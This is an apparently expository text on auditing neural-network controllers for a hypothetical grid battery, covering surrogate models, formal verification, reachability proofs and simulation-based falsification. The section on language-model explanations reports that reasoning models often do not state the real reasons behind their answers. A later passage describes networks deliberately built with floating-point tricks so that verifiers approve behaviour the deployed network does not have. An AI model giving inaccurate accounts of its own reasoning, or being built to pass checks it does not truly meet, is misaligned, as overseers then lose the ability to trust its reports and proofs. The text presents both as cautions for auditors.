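| In disturbances | Commands while the idle flow climbs by 5 MW per second and the flow reading is 5 MW too low |
| In closed loop | The highest line flow and the number of reversals when the network and the surrogate each control the same simulated grid |

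In each row, the auditor should report the largest difference as well as the average. The closed-loop check is needed because a surrogate can match the network closely in single steps and still behave differently over time. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a network balances a pole and holds it steady, but the tree fitted to the network can choose only from a few fixed forces, so under the tree's control the pole rocks from side to side. The paper therefore measures the largest angle the pole reaches and how often the force changes direction. On real equipment, frequent reversals can cause wear even if the pole never falls.

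### When the readable version behaves worse

People tend to assume that a simple controller is also a safer one. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, tested this on two standard problems, one of which was to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. They compared large networks with small ones and with short formulas. Each controller had trained in a simulator that calculates the motion in small time steps, and they then switched to a different standard way of calculating it. The physics and the length of the time step stayed the same. These are the average scores for the pendulum, where zero is perfect:

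| Controller | Simulator used in training | Other calculation method |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with ten hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from earlier research | −150 | −703 |
| Formula fitted by Cyranka and colleagues | −165 | −659 |

The earlier formula looked as good as the large network in the training simulator, but its average was about five times worse with the other method. Cyranka and colleagues traced the losses to persistent bad solutions, runs in which the pendulum never settles upright. They proved that some of these runs repeat forever, and for one of their formulas this happens even in the training simulator. Such runs begin from particular positions, so a good average can hide them.

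In the training simulator, the worst 1,000-step run found for the large network scored −426. The worst found for a fitted formula scored −9,870, which is exactly the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time. An engineer could have predicted this failure by reading the formula. Every term contains either the sine of the angle or the angular velocity, and both are zero when the pendulum hangs still, so the formula applies no force.

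On the other problem, swinging up a pole on a cart, the large network also scored better on average. But when the time step was halved, its worst run under one calculation method scored about −396,000, compared with −11,200 for the formula, so the study does not show that larger networks are always safer. Both problems are also far simpler than a power grid. The results do show that a surrogate can have serious faults of its own, even if its average performance matches the original's.

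Bastani and colleagues found an error in their 31-node decision tree for simplified Pong. The tree had played perfectly in test games, but proof software showed that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss. The original network handled that case correctly. The researchers added one question to the top of the tree, reran the software and found no more failures. Fixing a similar error in the network would have required retraining it.

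### Using a readable controller from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Her reasoning is that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its readers usually don't know which ones. She also argues that with structured data and meaningful inputs, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complicated one.

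Her argument fits the battery example, which has only five inputs, all with names an engineer knows. It fits less well when a controller processes thousands of sensor readings or the task needs a complicated response. The tree for the running robot reached 96% of the network's score but needed 4,879 rules, so it was hardly more readable than the network. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot with a simple linear controller could stand up but couldn't learn to walk efficiently. Chang and colleagues say that simplified copies typically perform worse than the networks they imitate.

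These cases show that some tasks need a complicated controller, but not that any given task does. Bastani and colleagues build on earlier findings that networks often do better than simpler models because they are easier to train, not because the simpler models can't represent the same behaviour. Where that is the reason, engineers can train a network, extract a decision tree from it, and discard the network.

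If the surrogate performs well enough, the owner should replace the network with it and have the auditor examine the surrogate. *MoËT* (2019) distinguishes high reward, which means that the surrogate does the job well, from high fidelity, which means that it resembles the original. Only reward matters once the network has been replaced, and any proof about the surrogate then applies to the controller in service. The auditor still has to test the surrogate from the beginning, because good results for the network are not evidence about the surrogate.

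Choosing the readable controller may cost the owner money. If the hypothetical battery earns €5 million a year with the network and 3% less with a 31-node tree, the tree costs the owner €150,000 a year. The owner can compare that with the cost of a longer audit and of the risks that remain after it.

If the owner keeps the network, the auditor can still use the surrogate to choose what to test. For example, if the surrogate has a rule that increases discharge as the line fills up, the auditor can try that case on the network. But Zhu and colleagues warn that a safety proof for the surrogate program does not automatically apply to the network, which may behave in ways the program does not reproduce. They instead use the program as an override for the network.

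### Explanations from language models

An auditor could save time by having a large language model turn a controller's records into fluent prose. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may explain a game-playing controller from what it learned about the game in its own training, instead of describing what the controller does. The same could happen with the battery. "It discharges when prices are high and holds back when the line is loaded" is a sensible guess about any grid battery, but it would be wrong for one whose network does the opposite at 490 MW.

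An auditor can test for this by giving the language model records from a second network with a deliberate fault, such as discharging more as the line fills up. If the description stays the same, it is worthless as evidence. The auditor can also have someone predict the network's commands for new readings using only the description, then measure how closely those predictions match the actual commands near the limits.

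When a language model issues the commands itself, it can also explain them. But the same process produces both the command and the explanation, and nothing guarantees that the explanation gives the real reasons for the command. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions and picking out the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

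Other work at Anthropic in 2025 compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the total in one set of internal steps and worked out the last digit in another. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, but the explanation did not match the calculation.

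Newer models have replaced all three, and their explanations may be more accurate. An auditor can check this directly on the controller being audited. Suppose a language model running the battery writes that it cut the discharge because the line was at 495 MW. The auditor changes the flow to 300 MW, keeps everything else the same, and runs the case several times, because the model's answers can vary from run to run. If the model still cuts the discharge each time, the flow was not necessary for the decision, and the auditor should change the other inputs one by one to find out which ones were.

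## Proving that the controller meets a requirement

A proof that a controller meets a requirement covers every value in a stated range, whereas changing the inputs one by one shows only what the controller does at the values tried. A neural network verifier is software that produces such proofs. An auditor gives it the network's weights, a range for each input and a requirement on the output. Like a model checker, it looks for a proof or a counterexample.

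### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at most 2, a bound too loose to prove the requirement.

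The requirement is true all the same. To reach 2, both units would have to output 1 at once, but the first is on only when x₁ is larger and the second only when x₂ is larger. The range method loses this connection because it handles each unit separately. Splitting the problem restores it:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1.

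These two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

### How a verifier does the same thing

One way to automate this is to hand the network to an optimisation solver as a mixed-integer program. Suppose a ReLU unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program gives the unit a switch b, which is 0 or 1, and four conditions on its output h:

h ≥ 0  
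h ≥ z  
h ≤ u·b  
h ≤ z − l·(1 − b)

If b is 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z. If b is 0, the first and third force h to be zero. The solver then searches for the largest possible output, and its answer is exact. But each undecided unit can double the number of combinations. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method scales poorly, and that the equations of a power grid make this worse because they are not linear.

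Bound propagation is faster and less exact. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. For a ReLU with an input between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, so in the example

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the requirement without a split. In larger networks, the lines usually leave some slack, which can be too much for a proof.

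If the bounds are too loose, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It splits the input range, or considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately, and computes new bounds for each part. The lines fit better on smaller parts, so the bounds are tighter. The verifier drops each part that it can prove and splits the rest again. The widely used verifier α,β-CROWN combines this with bound propagation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that it can process tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. In the verifier's name, α stands for the slopes of the lines, which the software adjusts to tighten the bounds, and β stands for multipliers that bring each on-or-off choice into the calculation.

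The verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "falsified" result comes with a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A "verified" result is much harder to check, so the auditor has to trust the tool or repeat the proof with another one.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, can help auditors choose a tool. The organisers run every entry on standard hardware and use standard file formats for the networks and requirements (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The developers choose their tools' settings for the competition, so an auditor who uses the default settings may get slower results.

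### Aircraft collision avoidance, from rules to networks

For decades, airliners have carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its logic by hand, and reviewers could read it. One flaw they found was that TCAS could fail to reverse its advice when one of the two crews flew against it. A proposed correction already existed when a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, killing 71 people. The Boeing's crew was descending on TCAS's advice, and the Tupolev's crew on an air traffic controller's instruction. A later version of TCAS corrected the reversal logic.

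Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the hand-written rules with a table. Engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the expected total penalty for every possible advisory in every situation. Anyone can look up an entry, but the table doesn't include the reasons behind it and is far too long to review row by row. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically which advisories are safe in which situations, then compared the table with their result and found situations in which the original table's advice was unsafe.

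The table for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, took up more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computers. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, each with 300 ReLU units. Together the networks needed only a few megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford checked them with an early verifier called Reluplex. They proved that networks met several requirements, such as giving the right advisory when the other aircraft is far away, and found a counterexample to another. A single check could take more than a day of computing.

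Current tools can resolve most of the same queries in seconds, and the networks have become a standard benchmark. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is a ready-made example for engineers who use the company's software.

But these requirements concern a single pass through a network, and a network can meet all of them and still give advice that leads two aircraft to collide within the next twenty seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, addresses this harder problem for a related set of networks that give only vertical advice. The set has one network, with 270 ReLU units, for each previous advisory. Earlier researchers had proved these networks correct in some special cases and incorrect in others. Teuber and colleagues examined every encounter within set ranges of height,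 speed and time in which the other aircraft flies level. They asked whether the networks' advice could lead to a near mid-air collision, defined by distances of 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | None | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | None | 0.28 |
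| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 7,846 | 4.45 |

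In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on earlier advice when the network advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The near-collision occurs six seconds later.

The two proofs don't cover encounters in which the other aircraft is climbing or descending. A less thorough search of those encounters found counterexamples for these two networks too. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work did, so it doesn't show that the networks warn the pilot when they should.

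### Proofs about the closed loop

To prove anything about what happens over time, the verifier needs both the network and a model of the plant. As before, x is the plant's state and f describes its physics. The controller's command is π(x), so the next state is f(x, π(x)).

**Reachable sets.** The software starts with R₀, the set of all permitted starting states, and computes for each step a set that satisfies

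Rₖ₊₁ ⊇ { f(x, π(x)) : x in Rₖ }

Each set contains every state that the system could reach from the previous set. If none of the first T sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for T steps. The software also has to bound the states the system passes through between control steps, since the plant keeps moving.

The sets are deliberately too large so that they miss nothing, but the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the state x starts between 0 and 1, and the controller subtracts half of it at each step. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk to less than 0.001. A crude calculation treats x and the command as unrelated, so in the first step it subtracts a command between 0 and 0.5 from a state between 0 and 1 and gets a range of −0.5 to 1. The calculated range grows by half at every step and is almost 58 wide after ten, so the calculation can't prove that the controller works,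 even though it does.

Good tools keep track of the connection between the controller and the system it controls. ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition", includes a category for learned controllers in closed loop. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) took part in 2026, on 12 benchmarks, down from five tools in 2025. An auditor therefore has fewer tools to choose from than when checking a network alone.

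A proof for T steps covers only those steps, but as Teuber and colleagues point out, a car's cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. The proof holds for any number of steps if every state reachable at the next step already lies inside the current set of reachable states, and no state reached along the way is unsafe.

**Lyapunov functions.** These prove that a system settles down. If x* is the desired resting state, a Lyapunov function V satisfies

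V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other x  
V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than x*

V is like a measure of distance from rest that falls at every step. For the controller that halves x, V(x) = x² works, because each step divides it by four. The second condition concerns the sign of one formula over a range of states, so a verifier such as α,β-CROWN can check it. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance near x*, where V hardly changes. The auditor should also check that the system can't leave the range in which V falls.

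A stable system settles after a disturbance, but it can exceed its limits before it does. In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make wind turbines support the frequency of a small grid after a sudden change in load. They built a Lyapunov condition into the training, which guarantees stability for a simplified linear model with four state variables. They didn't prove that the controller meets the other requirement, that the frequency stay above 59.5 Hz. In a detailed simulation of a 0.75 MW disturbance, the lowest frequency was about 59.35 Hz without the network and about 59.5 Hz with it. In the simplified model, some runs fell slightly below the limit because the network didn't imitate its teacher perfectly. They suggest training with a stricter limit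 to allow for this. They also set very small commands to zero before sending them to the turbine, a step that the stability condition doesn't include.

**Barrier certificates.** A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function B for which

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state  
B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state  
if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0

The system starts on the safe side of the barrier defined by B, and no step can take it across. Finding a suitable B is difficult. Researchers often train a second network to serve as B, but then they have to verify both that network and the controller. Teuber and colleagues report that comparable work had not got beyond networks of about 30 units.

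### One proof for the physics and one for the network

VerSAILLE, the method behind the collision avoidance results, divides the work. An engineer proves once, with no network involved, that a loose set of rules keeps the plant safe. A verifier then proves that the network always obeys those rules. For a car that follows another car, the steps are:

1. The engineer writes a control envelope, which states the accelerations that are allowed at each distance and speed. Full braking is always allowed, and gentler commands are allowed only if there is enough room.
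2. A theorem prover, KeYmaera X, helps to prove that any controller that stays within the envelope never hits the car in front. The proof uses the equations of motion and has no time limit. It also yields an invariant, the set of situations that the car can never leave while it follows the rules.
3. Software turns the envelope into a formula that says whether a given command is allowed in a given situation.
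4. The network verifier searches the invariant for a situation in which the network's command breaks the formula.

If no such situation exists, the car controlled by the network is safe for all time. Step 4 needs only one pass through the network, so it avoids the sets that grow at every step. The engineer can also take the envelope from published work. For the collision avoidance networks, Teuber and colleagues used the envelope that Jeannin's group had already proved safe.

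Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance grows with the square of speed. A second part of the method, Mosaic, therefore replaces the curves with straight pieces and sends the resulting linear questions to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original curve, because the straight pieces can produce false alarms. Without this check, one of the two safe collision avoidance networks would have failed verification. Mosaic also produced only about 19,000 questions for the collision avoidance study, while a simple rewriting of the conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion.

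In another test, on steering an airship in changing wind, a network that performed very well on average was unsafe in large parts of its input range. The failures occurred only in unlikely gusts, and the researchers needed verification to find them.

### Proving the battery's line limit

The same division works for the invented battery's closed-loop requirement that the line never carry more than 500 MW. The envelope needs only one rule, which limits the network's request to at most 20 MW when the measured flow is 480 MW or more. Below 480 MW, the network may request any amount.

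The proof assumes that the system stays within its operating domain. The idle flow is at most 490 MW and rises by at most 5 MW per second. Readings are wrong by at most 5 MW and are at most a second old when the battery acts on them. The fixed code changes the battery's power by 20 MW per second until it matches the network's command, which changes the line flow by 10 MW per second. Suppose the line now carries at most 500 MW.

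- *The reading is below 480 MW.* The true flow was then below 485 MW. Before a newer reading takes over, the battery can add at most 10 MW and the rest of the grid 5 MW, so the flow stays below 500 MW.
- *The reading is 480 MW or more, and the battery is above 20 MW.* The battery has to cut its power at the full rate, which lowers the flow by 10 MW per second while the rest of the grid adds at most 5. The flow falls.
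- *The reading is 480 MW or more, and the battery is at 20 MW or less.* It must stay at or below 20 MW, so it adds at most 10 MW to an idle flow of at most 490 MW.

In every case the line stays at or below 500 MW, so the flow minus 500 is a barrier certificate. This argument does not use the network's weights. The verifier needs them only to check that the output is at most 20 MW for every set of readings in the operating domain with a measured flow of at least 480 MW.

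For the toy network, this takes a minute by hand. In that range its output rises with the price and falls with the flow, so the worst case is a flow of exactly 480 MW at the highest price:

2(p − 50) − 3(480 − 450) = 2p − 190

The network's output stays within the envelope's 20 MW limit if the price is at most €105. The operating domain sets no limit on the price, so the requirement fails. At €200 the network's output is 210 MW, which the fixed code cuts to 100 MW, still five times the limit. The owner can change the controller or add a price limit to the operating domain. With a price limit, the owner would also have to decide what the battery does above it.

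### Results on larger systems

Many grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which is to find the cheapest generator settings that keep the grid within its limits. Giraud and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution on test grids with 57 to 793 buses (the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet). The fastest network was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver. They then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the worst violation of each limit for all loads between 60% and 100% of nominal.

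These results are for the voltage limits on the 793-bus grid and cover the networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Some networks had ordinary training, and others were trained with a penalty for large worst-case bounds. Values are multiples of the nominal voltage.

| Worst voltage violation | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Found in 5,000 test cases | 0.01 | 0.05 |
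| Proved upper bound | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The bound of 53 times the nominal voltage is valid but useless, because the true value could be anywhere between 0.01 and 53. Most of that gap probably comes from loose calculation. When the network is trained with the penalty, the true value lies between 0.05 and 0.35. The penalty made the network easier to verify, but the network's worst test result was a little worse and training took 28 hours instead of 20.

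Giraud and colleagues say that they verified all the operational limits, but by "verified" they mean that they proved how large a violation could be. They did prove that no lines overload on the 57-bus grid. On the largest grid, a voltage error of 0.35 would be far outside any normal limit, and they accept that the bound may need to be smaller before widespread use.

The battery's requirements on direction and sensitivity need a different kind of question, because each compares two passes through the same network. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, write such requirements as

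f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every state x and every permitted change s. Here f compares the two commands and d is the tolerance. The verifier receives two copies of the network whose inputs differ by s. If the line flow is the only input that may change, and only upwards, this is the direction requirement. If the flow may change by up to 5 MW either way and d is 10 MW, it is the sensitivity requirement.

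One study tried to verify requirements for Pensieve, a learned controller that picks one of six quality levels for a video stream. One requirement was that a faster connection should not lead to much lower quality. Each verifier had ten minutes per question. The verifiers resolved most questions when the inputs covered the middle 60 to 80% of their ranges, but returned "unknown" far more often over the full ranges.

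Network size strongly affected how many questions the verifiers could answer. A version with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward in training as one with 103,000, but left about 45% fewer questions open. Of the questions answered for the larger version, about 60% were answered by only one of the two verifiers. An owner who expects an audit should therefore try a small network first, and an auditor should have more than one verifier. Some questions that had a safe answer at one stage of training had counterexamples later, so an auditor can't carry a proof over to a retrained network.

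### Repair after a counterexample

When a proof fails, the obvious repair is to retrain the network on the counterexamples, but that can change its commands for every input. Another repair is to block the command that led to the violation, but this often comes too late, because a car may already be going too fast to stop when it reaches the last safe position.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that searches backwards for an earlier change. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into small cells and give one fixed command in each.

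1. The software computes reachable sets until one of them touches an unsafe state.
2. In the cells where this happens, it looks for another command that avoids the danger.
3. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
4. It combines the changes so that each cell has a single command, then recomputes the sets from the first step affected.

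The controller's commands stay the same in all other cells. On a cruise control problem, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for all time. The repaired controllers also earned more reward than the originals. When both methods were given the states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO changed about 8% of the controller's behaviour and retraining on the failures changed about 97%. A different retraining method, which was not given those states, never produced a controller that was safe in every test.

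In a simulated driving task, the original controller had completed 1,000 test runs without a problem, but the software found a possible violation after three steps. It changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and then completed the proof. Nobody knows whether the original controller was dangerous. The test runs almost never reached several of the changed cells, so either the tests missed a rare failure or the oversized sets produced a false alarm. The method has so far been tried only on systems with few state variables, and the battery's ReLU network would need a different method.

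A repair can also break another requirement. To make the toy network obey the 20 MW rule at prices up to €200, an engineer could raise the weight on the line flow from 3 to 10. At €200 and 480 MW, the output then drops from 210 MW to zero. But a sensor error of 5 MW would change the command by 50 MW, and the sensitivity requirement allows only 10 MW. A gentler repair is to cap the output, with the cap falling steadily from 100 MW at a measured flow of 440 MW to 20 MW at 480 MW. An error of 5 MW moves this cap by only 10 MW, though the network's weight on the line flow would still have to come down from 3 to 2. After any repair, the auditor has to rerun every proof, including those that succeeded before.

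### How a correct proof can mislead

**The requirement may apply to no inputs.** Suppose the pre-processing code divides the line flow by 600 before it reaches the battery's network, so that 480 MW becomes 0.8. An auditor who forgets this might check the requirement for network inputs of 480 or more. No such inputs exist, so the verifier reports success almost at once, whatever the network's weights. To catch this mistake, the auditor can try to prove something absurd over the same range, such as an output below −1,000 MW. If the verifier proves that too, the range contains no inputs.

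**The plant may differ from the model.** As in model checking, the proof covers only the model, and in the battery's model no reading is more than a second old. If readings were three seconds old, a true flow just under 485 MW could rise by 15 MW each second for three seconds before the battery reacts, reaching almost 530 MW. The verifier would still be right that the network obeys the 20 MW rule. The auditor therefore has to list the assumptions about the plant next to the result and have somebody check them by measurement on site.

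**The deployed arithmetic may differ from the proved arithmetic.** Many proofs treat weights and readings as exact numbers, but computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic,

(1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 = 0

because the format can't represent 16,777,217. The exact answer is 1. Researchers have built networks that contain such sums on purpose, so that a verifier approves behaviour that the running network doesn't have. In an honest network the differences are usually tiny, but they matter if the proof only just succeeds. They can also grow if the supplier compresses the weights to 8-bit numbers after the audit. The auditor should run the proof on the compressed version and leave a margin, for example by proving a limit of 19.9 MW when the envelope allows 20. The controllers of Kresse and colleagues avoid the problem on the controller's side because they are digital circuits that the software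 can represent exactly.

**The verifier may have a defect.** Tools have lost points for wrong answers in VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition. The theory behind a tool can also contain mistakes. Kresse and colleagues disclose that generative AI helped them derive the first version of the formulas that bound the motion between control steps, and that at least one author checked such material afterwards. An error in those formulas would invalidate every proof that uses them. Checking the most important results with a second verifier from a different group is worth the extra computing time.

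**A time-out may be mistaken for a proof.** This is probably the easiest mistake to make, because a report that lists only counterexamples looks the same whether the verifier finished or ran out of time. Giraud and colleagues handle time-outs correctly. Their software proves one limit on the violation, then tries to prove a smaller one. If the verifier runs out of time on the smaller limit, the software keeps the last one it proved. If it counted the time-out as a success, it would report the smaller limit without having proved it.

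The auditor should ask for separate counts of "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" results. If the verifier proves the requirement for 990 parts of the battery's operating domain and times out on ten, the requirement remains unproved for the whole domain, and those ten parts should be tested first in simulation.

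## Testing the controller in simulation, alone and with other equipment

Simulation can cover the conditions in which a verifier timed out, and it can include relays, delays and other controllers that would make a proof impractical. An auditor uses it to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. Finding failures involves searching for the worst conditions, however unusual, but to estimate a rate the auditor has to draw conditions in the proportions in which they occur in service. A search that turns up 40 failures in 1,000 runs doesn't imply a 4% failure rate in service, because it concentrated on bad conditions. A thousand clean runs under ordinary conditions can still miss a dangerous combination of conditions.

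### Searching for failures

Falsification is an automated search for a counterexample in the closed loop. The auditor turns a requirement into a score that shows how close a run came to violating it. For the invented battery's line limit, the score could be

score = 500 − highest line flow during the run (in MW)

A negative score is a violation. An optimisation program then looks for the conditions that give the lowest score.

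The two hand-written rules from the earlier example show how this works, because anyone can check the numbers. The battery targets +100 MW when the measured flow is below 490 MW and zero otherwise. It starts at zero, and readings are one second old.

| Idle flow at the start | Change during the run | Highest line flow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 MW | None | 490 MW | 10 |
| 475 MW | None | 495 MW | 5 |
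| 479 MW | None | 499 MW | 1 |
| 479 MW | Idle flow rises by 5 MW at 3 seconds | 499 MW | 1 |
| 479 MW | Idle flow rises by 5 MW at 2 seconds | 504 MW | −4 |

A pass-or-fail test would give the same result for the first four runs. The score shows that a higher starting flow brings the line closer to its limit, so the program tries more cases at higher flows and soon finds the bad timing. The program doesn't need the network's weights, which helps when a supplier won't disclose them.

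A search that only moves towards lower scores can get stuck. With a starting flow of 480 MW, the score jumps back to 10 because the battery reverses one step earlier, so the search could stop at 479 MW and miss even lower scores elsewhere. Most programs therefore restart from many points or sometimes accept a higher score along the way.

Margins for different requirements need a common scale before they can be compared. Suppose the program also checks the voltage, as a fraction of its nominal value, and uses the smaller margin. A voltage margin of 0.05 is comfortable but is numerically much smaller than a line margin of 5 MW, so the search would hardly ever examine the line. Dividing each margin by the size of its permitted range avoids this.

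Research tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach have automated falsification for more than a decade. If the search finds no violation, the requirement remains unproved. The auditor should report the number of runs and the smallest margin by which any run met the requirement, since a margin of 0.3 MW is a stronger reason to keep searching than one of 60 MW.

### Finding the likely failures

Falsification may return a freak event that will never happen in practice. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure instead. It uses reinforcement learning, but the learning program controls the disturbances and leaves the controller under test alone. In each second of a simulated run, it chooses the sensor errors, delays and changes in flow. Its reward for the run is roughly

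sum of log(probability of each disturbance) − penalty if no failure occurs

The penalty is smaller for a near miss, which guides the search towards failures. Among failures, the program gives higher scores to those that need more likely disturbances. If one flow reading in 1,000 arrives late, a failure that needs one late reading scores −6.9 (the natural logarithm of 0.001), while one that needs five independent late readings scores −34.5.

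Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and found likely sequences of events that ended in a simulated near mid-air collision. They later extended it to compare two systems by searching for cases in which one fails and the other does not. After retraining, an auditor could use this extension to compare the old and new networks under the same disturbances.

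In 2018 Mark Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing, and it found collisions. But in many collisions found this way, the pedestrian was at fault, for example by walking into the car. In 2019 Anthony Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour collisions in which the car had behaved improperly. For the battery, the auditor should likewise exclude disturbances that no controller could handle, such as a jump of 60 MW on a line already carrying 490 MW, or list them separately as a problem for the grid's planners.

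Engineers will want to retrain the network on the failures they find, and the auditor then needs new test cases, because the network could pass the old ones just by having learned them. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, face the same problem with networks that assess whether a grid is stable. They add the counterexamples from one set of cases to the training data. They use a separate, much larger set, which includes unfamiliar grid layouts, only to check the result, and they keep the failures it reveals out of training.

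### Estimating how often failures occur

Suppose the controller fails in a fraction p of all disturbances. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, and by convention draws the line where a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05  
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

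| Clean runs | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,339 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,015 |

The auditor needs 29,956 runs without a failure to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000 disturbances. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400 runs. If the engineers retrain the network after that failure, the count restarts at zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

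Whether a failure rate of one in 10,000 disturbances is good enough depends on how often disturbances occur and how many batteries use the controller. A battery that experiences 200 disturbances a year would fail about once in 50 years, but a fleet of 1,000 such batteries would have about 20 failures a year.

The runs also have to be independent. The 30,000 commands that the battery issues in eight hours and twenty minutes can't be counted as 30,000 tests, because they may all come from one calm afternoon and amount to a single test. Each run should start from a separately drawn grid state and disturbance.

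Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs. The auditor tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for it by giving each failure a weight:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over failed runs of p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of condition x in service, and q(x) is its probability in the test. Suppose readings arrive late in one disturbance in 1,000, and the auditor makes them late in half of 10,000 runs. Each failure with late readings then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of those runs fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is

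50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would probably have found no failure in 10,000 runs. In a study of cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle, Ding Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported that this approach made testing 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. Bae and Thorp used it for hidden relay failures.

The estimate of one in 100,000 covers only failures with late readings. The 5,000 runs with timely readings had no failures, but by the 3/n rule the failure rate there could still be up to 0.06%, or 60 times the estimate. Importance sampling measures a known danger efficiently but gives little information about conditions it samples less often. The weights can also be wrong. If late readings occur in one disturbance in 100, the true rate of these failures is ten times the estimate.

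### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most critical uses. Aviation authorities' usual standard is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same 3/n rule, showing that software meets this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 34 years even with 10,000 copies tested at once.

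If 1,000 computers each simulated the battery 100 times faster than real time, they would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. The result would be a failure rate only for the simulated battery, because nobody can show that the simulator includes everything that matters more often than once in a billion hours. For targets this strict, an owner needs proofs and simple protective devices as well as tests.

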